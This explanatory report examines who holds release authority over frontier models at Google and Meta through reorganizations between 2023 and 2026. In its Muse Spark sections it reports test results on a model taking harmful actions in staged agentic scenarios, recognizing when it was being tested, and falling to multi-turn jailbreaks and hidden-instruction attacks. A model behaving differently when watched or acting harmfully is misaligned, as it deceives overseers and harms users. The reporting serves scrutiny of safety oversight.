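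Google had a separate Responsible AI Council, where senior executives assessed new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. The central AI Principles team continued to review technologies before launch. A model for a new product could thus be reviewed by at least three groups. Google did not state which group would have the final say if one wanted to delay a launch and another didn't.

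A year and a half later, the wording had changed only slightly. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google (2025) described a system of launch requirements and reviews by its leadership. It wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council gives guidance during a model's development and later reviews its test results. The council's "decisions inform releases", which is somewhat stronger than making recommendations but still implies that somebody else decides on the release.

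The council is also part of the organization it reviews. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council's co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president of responsibility. Both know the laboratory well and can presumably get answers from any of its teams. But as chief operating officer, Ibrahim shares responsibility for delivering on time, so she has a stake in what the council decides.

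Google then moved more of the process into Google DeepMind, transferring the Responsible AI teams in April 2024 and the Gemini app team in October. By the end of that year, Hassabis was in charge of the people who built the models, those who turned them into an app and many of those who studied their risks. He could now settle conflicts between these groups quickly, but he also had a reason to want the app to succeed. The moves did not necessarily change who had the right to delay a model.

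### Three versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Its capability thresholds are called "critical capability levels". Google published three versions between May 2024 and September 2025, and they differ considerably on who has to approve what.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) says that if a model approached a critical level before suitable protections were ready, "we" would pause its deployment or further development, or take other measures to keep it from reaching that level unprotected. It does not name an executive or council with the authority to order this. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

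Nine months later, Google DeepMind filled the gap in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which named three councils: its own AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If early tests suggested, for example, that a new model could greatly help a poorly funded group cause mass casualties, staff would assess how close the model was to the critical level and write a response plan, which one or more of the councils would have to approve. If the model had reached that level, developers would build safeguards and write a safety case. The model could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate.

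Under this rule, a council could on paper block a release by refusing to accept the safety case, though none of the three versions calls this a veto. This is the strongest documented authority over a release at Google in this period. However, the framework introduces its list of councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so the company can choose which of them is appropriate or use another. The framework does not specify what happens when councils disagree, or whether Pichai or Hassabis could overrule them. It also does not require a safety case for a model that stays below every critical level.

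Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the names again, leaving an unspecified "appropriate governance function" to judge the safety case. But the rule became stricter about which uses it covers. Version 2.0 applied it to "general availability", which may have left room for a limited or experimental launch like Bard's. Version 3.0 applies it to all external deployments and to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

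| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do staff test a model? | Aim: after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning | Regularly, and after exceptional gains in ability | For a new model's first external release, and after important gains in ability |
| Who approves the response plan? | Nobody named | "Appropriate" bodies, with three councils as examples | Nobody named |
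| Who has to accept the safety case? | Nobody named | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Which uses wait for this approval? | No approval step described | General availability | External deployments; large internal ones for models that speed up AI research |
| What if protections are not ready? | Google DeepMind "would" stop deployment or development, or take other measures | The response plan "may" include a stop | No explicit stop, but the release needs an accepted safety case |

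Deleting the councils' names made it harder to hold Google to what the document says. An outsider can check whether a named council still exists after a reorganization and ask who sits on it, which is not possible with a "governance function". Google may have had a harmless reason for the change, since companies often rename committees and a general term saves them from revising the document each time.

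Version 3.0 also gives whoever judges the safety case more discretion. They may consider whether another company already offers a model with similar abilities and weaker protections, since Google's release would then add little to the danger. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

### The image generator in February 2024

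In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Somebody at Google therefore had the authority to withdraw a feature already in use. This doesn't mean a reviewer could have blocked the feature before launch, when there was no public anger to support the decision.

The framework could not have helped, because its first version came out three months later and covered autonomous action, biology, cyberattacks and AI research, not misleading pictures. The feature fell under the ordinary reviews, and the people involved worked in different parts of the company. Google DeepMind developed the models, the team behind the Gemini app had not yet joined it, and the Responsible AI teams still belonged to Manyika's organization. Each group could have assumed that another had checked the pictures,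 or reviewers may have noticed the fault and been overruled.

According to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former senior employee claimed that Google ignored experts who had judged the chatbot unsafe in an AI Principles review and advised against turning it on. Gennai allegedly edited their answers and sent the product on to the leadership. This account sounds much like the one of Bard's launch a year earlier. It comes from one unnamed person and concerns the chatbot as a whole, so it adds little to what is known about the image generator.

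### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the model still had no model card, in apparent violation of promises Google had made to the U.S. government and at two international meetings. In October 2023, Google and other companies had committed to a G7 code of conduct that asks them to report publicly on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of advanced AI systems. Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it also promised to be open about its risk assessments and their results.

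Version 2.0 of the framework had been in force for less than two months. Its disclosure rules cover what Google would tell governments about a model that had reached a critical level and posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to the public. They do not require a published model card for release, so the councils could have done everything the framework asked and the model could still have appeared without a card. A missing card also does not prove that anyone skipped a test, because the results may have existed inside the company.

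In its report to the OECD, dated April 22, Google wrote that it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports that included the results of its safety evaluations. This wording does not commit Google to publishing a model card on the day of a launch, when customers and outside researchers need it most. Google also did not specify in the report who is responsible for making sure that a card is published.

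The card came out that April, but the criticism continued. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. Google was not the only company with thin or missing documentation. Fortune reported in the same article that OpenAI did not plan to publish a technical report for GPT-4.1, although it had published a technical safety report for two other new models.

### How much of this came from the merger?

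Bard launched before the merger, so the merger cannot have caused its launch. By April 2023, Google already had voluntary reviews, a fast track, lower pass marks and reviewers who could not stop a launch. It had these problems largely because its leaders were afraid of falling behind OpenAI, and the same fear led to the merger. The difference between Google in 2022 and Google in 2024 therefore includes the effects of competition as well as any effects of the merger.

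The merger may have put DeepMind's council of senior leaders under more pressure, even if the council's procedure stayed the same. Alba and Love note that before the merger, people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group that worked on ideas without direct uses in Google's products. Afterwards, DeepMind was responsible for the models those products depended on. A month's delay to Gemini at the council's request could affect Google's search business, whereas the same delay to a scientific paper would upset a few colleagues. The merger was only one step in this change, because Alphabet had already announced in February 2023 that it would stop counting DeepMind among its more speculative investments.

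The image generator's failure in February 2024 is the strongest case against the merger. Brain and the Responsible AI teams had both belonged to Google Research until April 2023. The merger moved only Brain, so for a year many of Google's model builders and many of its fairness specialists had different bosses. The failure happened during that year and involved the kind of question these specialists study. Two months later, Google ended the separation by moving the specialists closer to the model builders. But Google DeepMind had its own staff for ethics and safety assessments throughout, and reviewers had lost arguments in the old organization too.

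By March 2025, the model builders, the app team and the Responsible AI teams all worked in Google DeepMind, and the framework named three councils. But Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

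## What changed at Google when its AI leadership and responsibility team moved in 2026?

On August 5, 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily leadership of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. About four weeks later, a team of roughly 90 people who assess the dangers of Google's AI models was due to move from the laboratory to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. When Sundar Pichai announced the new leadership, he did not say who would approve model releases.

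### Kavukcuoglu's growing responsibilities

In June 2025, two months after it published the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect. He also remained Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. His new job was to build the models into Google's products more smoothly, quickly and efficiently, according to a memo quoted in *Google has appointed a chief ai architect*. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* reports that he also moved from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

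In August 2026, Pichai expanded Kavukcuoglu's role and made him senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, according to an email reprinted in the Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and still runs the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Jeff Dean left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research, with Alphabet as a founding investor.

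Hassabis, as Google DeepMind's chief executive, used to sit between Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and Pichai, and could presumably hold back a model that Kavukcuoglu wanted to launch. Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), but he runs both the teams that build the models and the team whose app depends on them. If evaluators ask him for another month of testing, he has to weigh their request against his own launch plans, and only Pichai is above him.

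The new arrangement helps accountability. The model builders and the app team answer to the same man, so it would be harder for them to blame each other after a harmful launch. Pichai called him responsible for "all aspects of model development" in a post quoted in the Tribune's *Alphabet reshuffles AI leadership; appoints Demis Hassabis as Chief Scientist*. If that includes the safety tests and the decision to release, it is clearer who is in charge at Google than it was for Bard.

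As chair, Hassabis can influence a launch but has no right to decide whether it goes ahead, unless Google gave him one privately. In many companies the chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Pichai described no such board at Google DeepMind. He wrote only that Hassabis would stay close to the teams, "advising across models and research". As a Nobel laureate and the laboratory's co-founder, Hassabis will no doubt be listened to.

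### What the announcement left open

Pichai told staff that they had to "accelerate all this work". He did not mention safety reviews or any review body, or say whether Kavukcuoglu could overrule one. According to 9to5Google (2026), Hassabis wrote in his own note that it was critical to "get the next steps right" as AGI approached. This is a serious warning, but it doesn't assign a duty to anyone.

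It's uncertain whether Google lost a cautious leader when Hassabis stepped back. Some people who had worked with him felt he put science ahead of near-term revenue, according to a Reuters report that Hindustan Times cites. A leader with those priorities might accept a delay more readily. But valuing science over revenue is different from prioritizing safety, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card while Hassabis was chief executive.

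Three Google DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as Google absorbed it. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Much of their unhappiness was about power shifting from London to Mountain View and DeepMind losing its identity. The shift could also affect releases, because the Responsibility and Safety Council consists of the laboratory's senior leaders, whose recommendations will carry less weight if people elsewhere in Google make the important decisions.

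Google also lost experience through the departures. Oriol Vinyals, a technical co-lead of Gemini, left with Dean, and Gemini's other co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI in June. They presumably knew much about the models' weak points that nobody had written down. Dean was on the Advanced Technology Review Council in 2023, and if he was still a member when he left, the council has lost one of its most experienced engineers. A Google spokesperson said the changes involving Hassabis and Dean were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but Kavukcuoglu has to deal with both at once.

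He took over under heavy commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, and Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower on the day of the announcement. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been trying to motivate staff, as he did after ChatGPT launched, according to *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. As a founder, Brin can still press staff to work faster, even though Pichai's email gave him no role in Google DeepMind.

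### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

The Wall Street Journal first reported the testers' transfer to global affairs in late August. Its reporter Erin Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects. The transfer was part of a broader integration of Google DeepMind with the rest of the company, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's report.

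Members of the team feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so would no longer know which questions to ask. For example, the developers might give a new model a tool for searching scientific databases. An evaluator who works alongside them would hear about the tool early and plan a biological test in which the model uses it. An evaluator in another division might not hear about it, even if nobody hid it from her, and might test the model without it. Her report would then describe a weaker system than the one customers will receive.

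The team also worried about its independence. Global affairs has to persuade lawmakers and protect Google's reputation. A study that found chatbots were harming some users could be awkward for colleagues arguing against a chatbot law. Those colleagues could weaken such research without suppressing it, by asking for more evidence, delaying publication or cutting the budget for the next study.

Some of the affected staff asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. The refusal kept the group's expertise together, which matters for tests that few people know how to run, but some of those who tried to leave may resign.

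Google denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Like the earlier descriptions of its councils, this statement describes the teams as informing decisions but does not specify who will make them.

In 2024 Google had moved staff in the other direction, bringing Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind on the argument that they should be close to the models. *Building for our AI future* reports that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing, and promised that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google evidently wants its responsibility staff to be close both to the models and to one another, and has changed its mind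 about which matters more. OpenAI had put its safety teams under research a month before the news of Google's transfer.

There is a reasonable case for the team's new position. The evaluators' pay and promotions no longer depend on Kavukcuoglu, who wants to launch the models they test. The head of global affairs has no Gemini launch date to meet and may worry more than an engineer about lawsuits and regulators. Kent Walker sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council when he led global affairs in 2023. If the division's head still has a seat there, the team has gained a more direct route to one of Google's highest review bodies.

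A good reporting line would not make up for poor access, however. The transfer would be much less worrying if Google guaranteed the evaluators early versions of each model, access to the developers' plans and a minimum number of days for testing. It would also help if the evaluators could take a disagreement to a council without first getting approval from managers in global affairs.

### An earlier ethics team in the same division

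Google made a similar move in 2022, when it placed its Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, in the compliance unit of global affairs. The company described this as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers.

The two reviewers who recommended blocking Bard in March 2023 worked for Gennai in global affairs, a division that was supposed to be at a distance from the product. Being outside the product teams may have made it easier for them to write the recommendation, but it did not ensure that the recommendation reached the executives who approved the launch. Gennai reportedly removed it from the document.

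By early 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, four people familiar with the changes said. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's summary of the same report.

This is only one case, and the two teams differ. Gennai's was small and reviewed products for ethical problems, many of them matters of judgment. The team that Google transferred in 2026 has about 90 people and runs tests whose results are harder to alter. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, a manager can soften the summary but will find it hard to dispute the transcript. The Bard episode still gives the evaluators good reason to ask who will read their findings, and whether anyone in global affairs can change them first.

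### The councils and the updated framework

Exame's *Progresso com responsabilidade* (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim stepped down as chief operating officer in January 2026 to become chief AI readiness officer. Google DeepMind lists her and Helen King as co-chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council. The change probably makes Ibrahim a better chair, because she no longer runs operations and should have less of a stake in delivering models on time.

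Lila Ibrahim's new job is to anticipate what AI will be able to do, have her teams study the consequences in advance, and be ready to test models and help shape policy. She also works with governments' AI safety institutes. Stackforce's undated profile *Lila Ibrahim* lists both the Responsibility team and Frontier AI Global Affairs as teams she leads. If the profile is accurate, the responsibility staff already shared a boss with policy staff inside Google DeepMind, so the transfer looks less like a sudden mixture of safety and lobbying. The staff would still lose the advantage of having a boss who was a senior leader of the laboratory and had direct access to the people building the models.

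It is unclear whether Ibrahim kept the team when it was transferred. In August, Fortune (2026) described her as one of the most senior executives still at Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit's *AI Regulation Must Balance Safety With Innovation* reports that she said safety must be part of AI development from the outset. That will be harder if the people who test for safety belong to another division.

King, the vice president of responsibility, co-chairs a council of Google DeepMind's leaders. If she moved with the responsibility team, she now works outside Google DeepMind. She might speak more freely on the council because Kavukcuoglu would not be her boss, but she might also hear about new models later than the other members.

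Google last updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, with version 3.1. According to Dünya's *Google DeepMind yöneticisini geceleri uyutmayan iki yapay zekâ sorunu*, the framework calls for finding dangerous abilities early, testing models regularly and preparing safeguards in advance. The risks it covers include biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the uncontrolled automation of AI research, and models that act against human goals. At the time of the update, four months before Hassabis stepped down, the biological testers still worked in his laboratory.

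Version 3.0 of the framework doesn't name its "governance function," so the text would need no correction after a reorganization, whoever ran Google DeepMind. It would still look up to date if everyone who used to perform the function had left. Google could fix this by publishing the name and chair of the body that approves safety cases, and updating them when someone changes jobs.

### Gemini 4 Argon as a first test

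On September 30, 2026, Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It was the first flagship release under Kavukcuoglu and came about four weeks after the responsibility team was due to move.

The restriction shows that the new leadership was willing to hold back a general release even though Google was badly behind schedule. A careful company might limit a powerful model to a few customers while evaluators watch how they use it, but companies also restrict access when they are short of chips, have an unfinished product, or want to serve their largest customers first. The restriction alone cannot show which reason applied, or whether a council insisted on it.

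Argon's timing also makes it a poor test of the transfer. Hassabis praised Google's progress on Gemini 4 in his August 5 note, so the model was well under way before the testers were due to leave. They may have planned or finished many of the tests while they still worked beside the developers. Any loss of access would be more likely to show in the next model, which the team will have to follow from outside the laboratory throughout its development.

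Three facts about Argon would be more informative than the restriction: who accepted the safety case, if the model needed one; when the biological and chemical tests ended; and what has to happen before Google opens the model to everyone. If Google widens access after a named body has accepted a new safeguard, the reviews probably still have some influence. If it does so because a rival has launched a competing model, the restriction was a weak safety measure.

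## Who was responsible for Meta's safety framework through its repeated reorganizations?

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 without naming anyone who had to approve a model. By the end of October, it had split its AI organization, gathered the teams in a new laboratory and cut about 600 jobs there, without changing the framework. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a version that puts two officers in charge of model approvals. One is the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models. The other is a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. Google had done the opposite seven months earlier, when it deleted the names of its councils.

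### The first framework and its unnamed leaders

Meta (2025) summarized its procedure as "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide". Staff would compare a planned model with similar existing ones. If they expected the new model to far exceed the others, they would work out in advance how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe. They would then test the model, write up the risks and add protections. The research or product team would review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields if needed. "A leadership team" would then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand better protections.

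The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model that gave attackers significant help counted as high risk, and Meta would not release it until protections had brought the risk down to moderate. Meta admitted that it could not yet use its tests to put a definite number on "significant", so the rating depended on experts' judgment, and "senior-level decision-makers" gave it final approval.

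On paper, a model needed these leaders' approval. But outsiders could not tell who the leaders were, whether the same people rated a model and approved it, or who would replace them if they left. Employees may have known, if Meta kept an internal list.

### From a phone call to a new laboratory

Meta split its AI organization in May 2025, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was already planning a larger change. He was unhappy with Llama, Meta's family of models at the time, and in April he had called Wang, then 28 and head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They talked for about 44 minutes, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026). Two days later, Wang sent a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place, favoring a small team of exceptional people who were free to rebuild the work.

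Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and in June Wang took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. He had never led the training of a frontier model, so he had probably never had to decide whether one was safe enough to release, although Scale's work had brought him into close contact with the companies that did. Zuckerberg chose him partly for his ability to recruit. The laboratory's core group still has fewer than 200 people and depends on much larger engineering, infrastructure and product teams elsewhere in Meta.

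The job cuts came on October 22. They affected FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, and the AI product and infrastructure teams, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025). Meta spared TBD Lab, which works on the company's large language models, and kept hiring for it.

Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of the year. Neither version of the framework gives the chief AI scientist a role in approving models, so his departure did not leave a gap in the published procedure, though he may still have had informal influence. Both versions describe Meta's safety procedures as building on the experience of FAIR and the product teams. Meta repeated this in 2026, after cutting staff in both FAIR and the product teams.

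The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists no revisions between February 3, 2025, and April 7, 2026, so anyone who relied on the published framework in December 2025 was reading a text written before all of these changes. The leadership team in the first version may have become Wang and his deputies in June, or it may have remained a group of executives from across Meta. Meta published no explanation of how the new laboratory fit into the old procedure.

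### What "fewer conversations" means for a review

Wang promised in his memo that decisions would need "fewer conversations" and that each person would be "more load-bearing". He was writing about the speed and scope of people's work in general and did not mention safety reviews.

His arithmetic is sound. If six people all have to agree, there are 15 pairs who may need to talk, compared with six pairs among four people. Many of these conversations achieve little, and a researcher who needs approval from three managers with the same information is right to want just one. Having fewer approvers can also ease the problem of many hands.

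However, a safety review consists largely of conversations, because a biologist and an engineer may together spot a danger that neither would see alone. The first framework depended on conversations among reviewers from engineering, product management, compliance, privacy, legal and policy. Wang did not distinguish in his memo between conversations that repeat a check and those that add one.

A team of "load-bearing" people is also more fragile, because more duties depend on each person staying. A small team can guard against this with written procedures and deputies, but both take time, which the cuts were meant to save.

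None of this shows that the cuts weakened Meta's reviews. The reports list the affected teams but not how many, if any, of the people who lost their jobs had tested models or reviewed risks. But Meta kept hiring people to build models while cutting the teams around them, so each remaining reviewer outside TBD Lab may have had more to review.

### Two officers with overlapping powers

The second framework filled the largest gap in the first. In its change log, Meta lists the naming of the two officers as "responsible decision-makers" among the main changes. The governance rules give them these tasks:

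- The chief AI officer *and* the Director rate a model's risk before protections. The rating determines which security measures Meta must have in place before it can consider releasing the model.
- The chief AI officer *or* the Director then decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require better protections.
- The chief AI officer oversees the whole process and supervises the Director. The Director is responsible for carrying out the risk assessments and for the published reports, "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for releases.

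The word "or" in the rule on release seems to let the Director approve a model alone, but the last rule requires approval from Wang, the chief AI officer. Wang probably must approve every release, while the Director can prepare the decision and send a model back for more work. But Meta doesn't explain what happens if the Director sends a model back and Wang wants to release it anyway. Wang could cite the "or" and approve the model himself.

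The Director has a stronger position when the two officers rate the risk. Suppose the Director thinks a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon and rates it high, while Wang rates it moderate. If "and" means both must agree, the model has no rating and cannot move towards release. The Director would then have a useful veto, but Meta does not call it one or say how the officers should settle a disagreement. As the Director's supervisor, Wang can presumably influence the Director's pay and prospects.

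Wang also has to make sure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. Companies rarely assign this duty to a particular executive in public. If the Director's team were too small to finish its tests, Meta could not easily claim that nobody was in charge of staffing it. But Wang also has to staff the teams that build models, and those teams compete with the testers for chips.

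His success depends on releasing good models. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure of the AI effort would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Exame puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure. A person under this much pressure can still stop a dangerous model, and would have good reason to if a disaster could ruin the company. The decision is harder when a delay would certainly hurt the company but the danger is uncertain.

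| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the risk? | "Senior-level decision-makers" | The chief AI officer and the Director |
| Who approves a release? | "A leadership team" | Either officer in one passage; the chief AI officer in another |
| Who carries out the process? | Nobody named | The Director, supervised by the chief AI officer |
| What happens at high risk? | No release until protections lower the risk to moderate | Release only with protections that lower the risk to moderate or below |
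| What happens at critical risk? | Development stops until protections are adequate | Development continues only if the risk is "within acceptable levels" |
| Who confirms changes to the framework? | Nobody named | Both officers |

### The checks on the two officers

Meta describes several checks from outside the laboratory. An "internal governance function" periodically reviews its risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance with regulations. New launches across the company also go through a mandatory risk review, in which staff must show that they have dealt with the risks. This review covers far more than frontier models. It could catch a model the two officers had wrongly approved, but only if its reviewers could understand the evidence on, say, virology. Meta doesn't say whether any of these bodies can overturn the officers' decision.

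Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports ultimately go to the governance function, the Director and the chief AI officer, so an evaluator's complaint that Wang ignored a test result would reach Wang. Anonymity would protect the evaluator less than usual, because only a few people may know about the result. Meta was still developing parts of this procedure when it published the framework.

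Meta separates testers from model builders more strictly, keeping certain tests from the teams that train its models so that they cannot prepare a model for the questions. It had reason to be careful, because critics accused it in April 2025 of training a model on test material. A Meta executive denied this at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta now promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it properly. A reorganization doesn't automatically trigger an update. But the change log lets outsiders see when Meta replaces one of the two offices, which they could not do with the unnamed leadership team.

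### New thresholds on the eve of a release

Meta rewrote its capability thresholds in the same revision. At the critical level, "stop development" became "develop with mitigations", and at the high level, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The first version also let Meta continue once it had lowered the risk enough, so these changes may be a smaller retreat than they sound. The new rules are stricter about which models reach the critical level. Previously, a model reached it only if an attacker could not carry out the attack without the model, but now the model generally only has to make a material difference. Meta also added the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

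The timing is more troubling, because Meta probably had many of the safety results for Muse Spark, the first model of its new Muse family, when it settled the new rules. Meta dated the new framework April 7, 2026, and announced the results a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), but staff had tested versions of the model at regular intervals during training.

Meta's safety framework gives a rate of at most 50% on a test of "agent misalignment" as an example of an acceptable result. The test measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged situations. Muse Spark took them in 47.7% of cases, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta reported 0% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

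Meta could have chosen the 50% pass mark after seeing Muse Spark's score. But Meta calls the number illustrative and applies it only to models with certain abilities. The Meta AI assistant also did not yet let Muse Spark use the outside tools that many autonomy tests assume. Other example pass marks were far from Muse Spark's results. On one set of dangerous biology questions, the model had to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and the released system did so 98% of the time. Meta could settle the question by publishing when it chose the 50% figure.

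### What the Muse Spark report shows

The report is the best evidence that Meta could still carry out a serious review after the reorganizations. Its evaluators found that without protections, Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. The model did much better than human experts on some questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta then trained it to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for users who kept trying, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Outside testers found a few ways around the protections, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

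Meta also published unfavorable results about Muse Spark, much of which a team that only wanted to please its managers could have left out. Attackers who adapted their requests over several turns got the model to break the content rules 44.6% of the time, more often than they did with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an independent testing company, found that Muse Spark recognized it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users. Meta investigated and found an effect on behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the launch decision.

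The report was written by employees of the organization it assesses, and it credits a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team within Meta Superintelligence Labs, as well as an AI security team. The assessors therefore worked close to Wang and the people building the models. Apollo's involvement provides some independence, but Meta chose which outside findings to include in its summary.

The report gives more detail about who made the decisions than anything Meta had published before. The chief AI officer and the Director were the "key decision-makers" for the risk ratings, and they consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. But Meta uses this phrase only for the ratings. It writes that "we" release Muse Spark, without naming the person who approved the launch. Under the framework, that person should have been Wang.

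The report is dated April 28, which is 20 days after Meta first described its findings. The framework only calls for a report "in a timely manner", and an earlier version may have been available. If not, outside researchers had to rely on Meta's short summary until April 28.

### The names disappear again in July

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9. Unlike its predecessor, it was available to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. This time Meta dated the report the same day. Meta reports that scores on Cybench, a set of security puzzles that tests hacking ability, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta could no longer rule out that the model without protections was high-risk for cyberattacks, and it added protections for developers' use.

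The protections had improved too. The rate of harmful actions on the misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. In a test where attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, their success rate fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. These are Meta's own measurements, but they suggest that the safety staff had enough time and influence to fix weaknesses they had reported in April. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* had also assessed a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, and found no change in its risk levels.

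Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), however, gives less detail about who made the decision. Its governance section is three sentences long, mentions neither officer, and refers only to "oversight and decision-making processes". The framework requires reports on new models to detail the internal process that recommended them for release. Meta may have thought this unnecessary because the process had not changed since April, and the July report often refers readers to the earlier one for methods. But in July the model became available to outside developers and Meta first considered it potentially high-risk for cyberattacks, so the names would have been more useful than before.

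The contact person was Summer Yue in the first report and Nathaniel Li in the second, though both reports credit the same teams. Neither report gives the contact's job title, and a contact person isn't necessarily responsible for the decision, so this change alone does not show that a new Director took over.

### The Muse release that Zuckerberg delayed

On September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". If that is true, somebody at Meta had the power to hold back an important product and used it. This would be better evidence that Meta's release process works than any safety report, since a company can write an excellent report on a model it would have launched regardless.

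It is not clear what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. An agent can read someone's email or spend their money even if the model inside it is harmless as a chatbot, so security work on it could mean protecting users' accounts rather than preventing the kind of catastrophe the framework covers.

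Zuckerberg's full post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), does not give the original launch date, the problem that caused the delay or the name of the person who ordered it. He wrote that "we" delayed the launch as part of Meta's day-to-day work. Wang or the Director may have used their powers under the framework, or Zuckerberg may have made the decision himself. The product may also have been late for ordinary technical reasons, with safety work filling the extra months.

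Zuckerberg had a reason to present the delay as he did. A few days earlier, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory could set a safe pace for itself, and used Muse as his example. He also pointed to laboratories' legal liability if their models cause harm. That motive doesn't make his claim about the delay false, and a delay of several months would have hurt a company in Meta's position. To support the claim, Meta could publish the finding that led to the delay and the date when someone judged the problem fixed.

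### The offices that lasted

Meta's first framework named no responsible office, so there was none to carry over through the reorganizations of 2025. Zuckerberg remained chief executive, and the board still oversaw the company. Either could have stopped a model, but neither version of the framework gives the chief executive a role in release decisions. Only the second version mentions the board, which it says oversees compliance.

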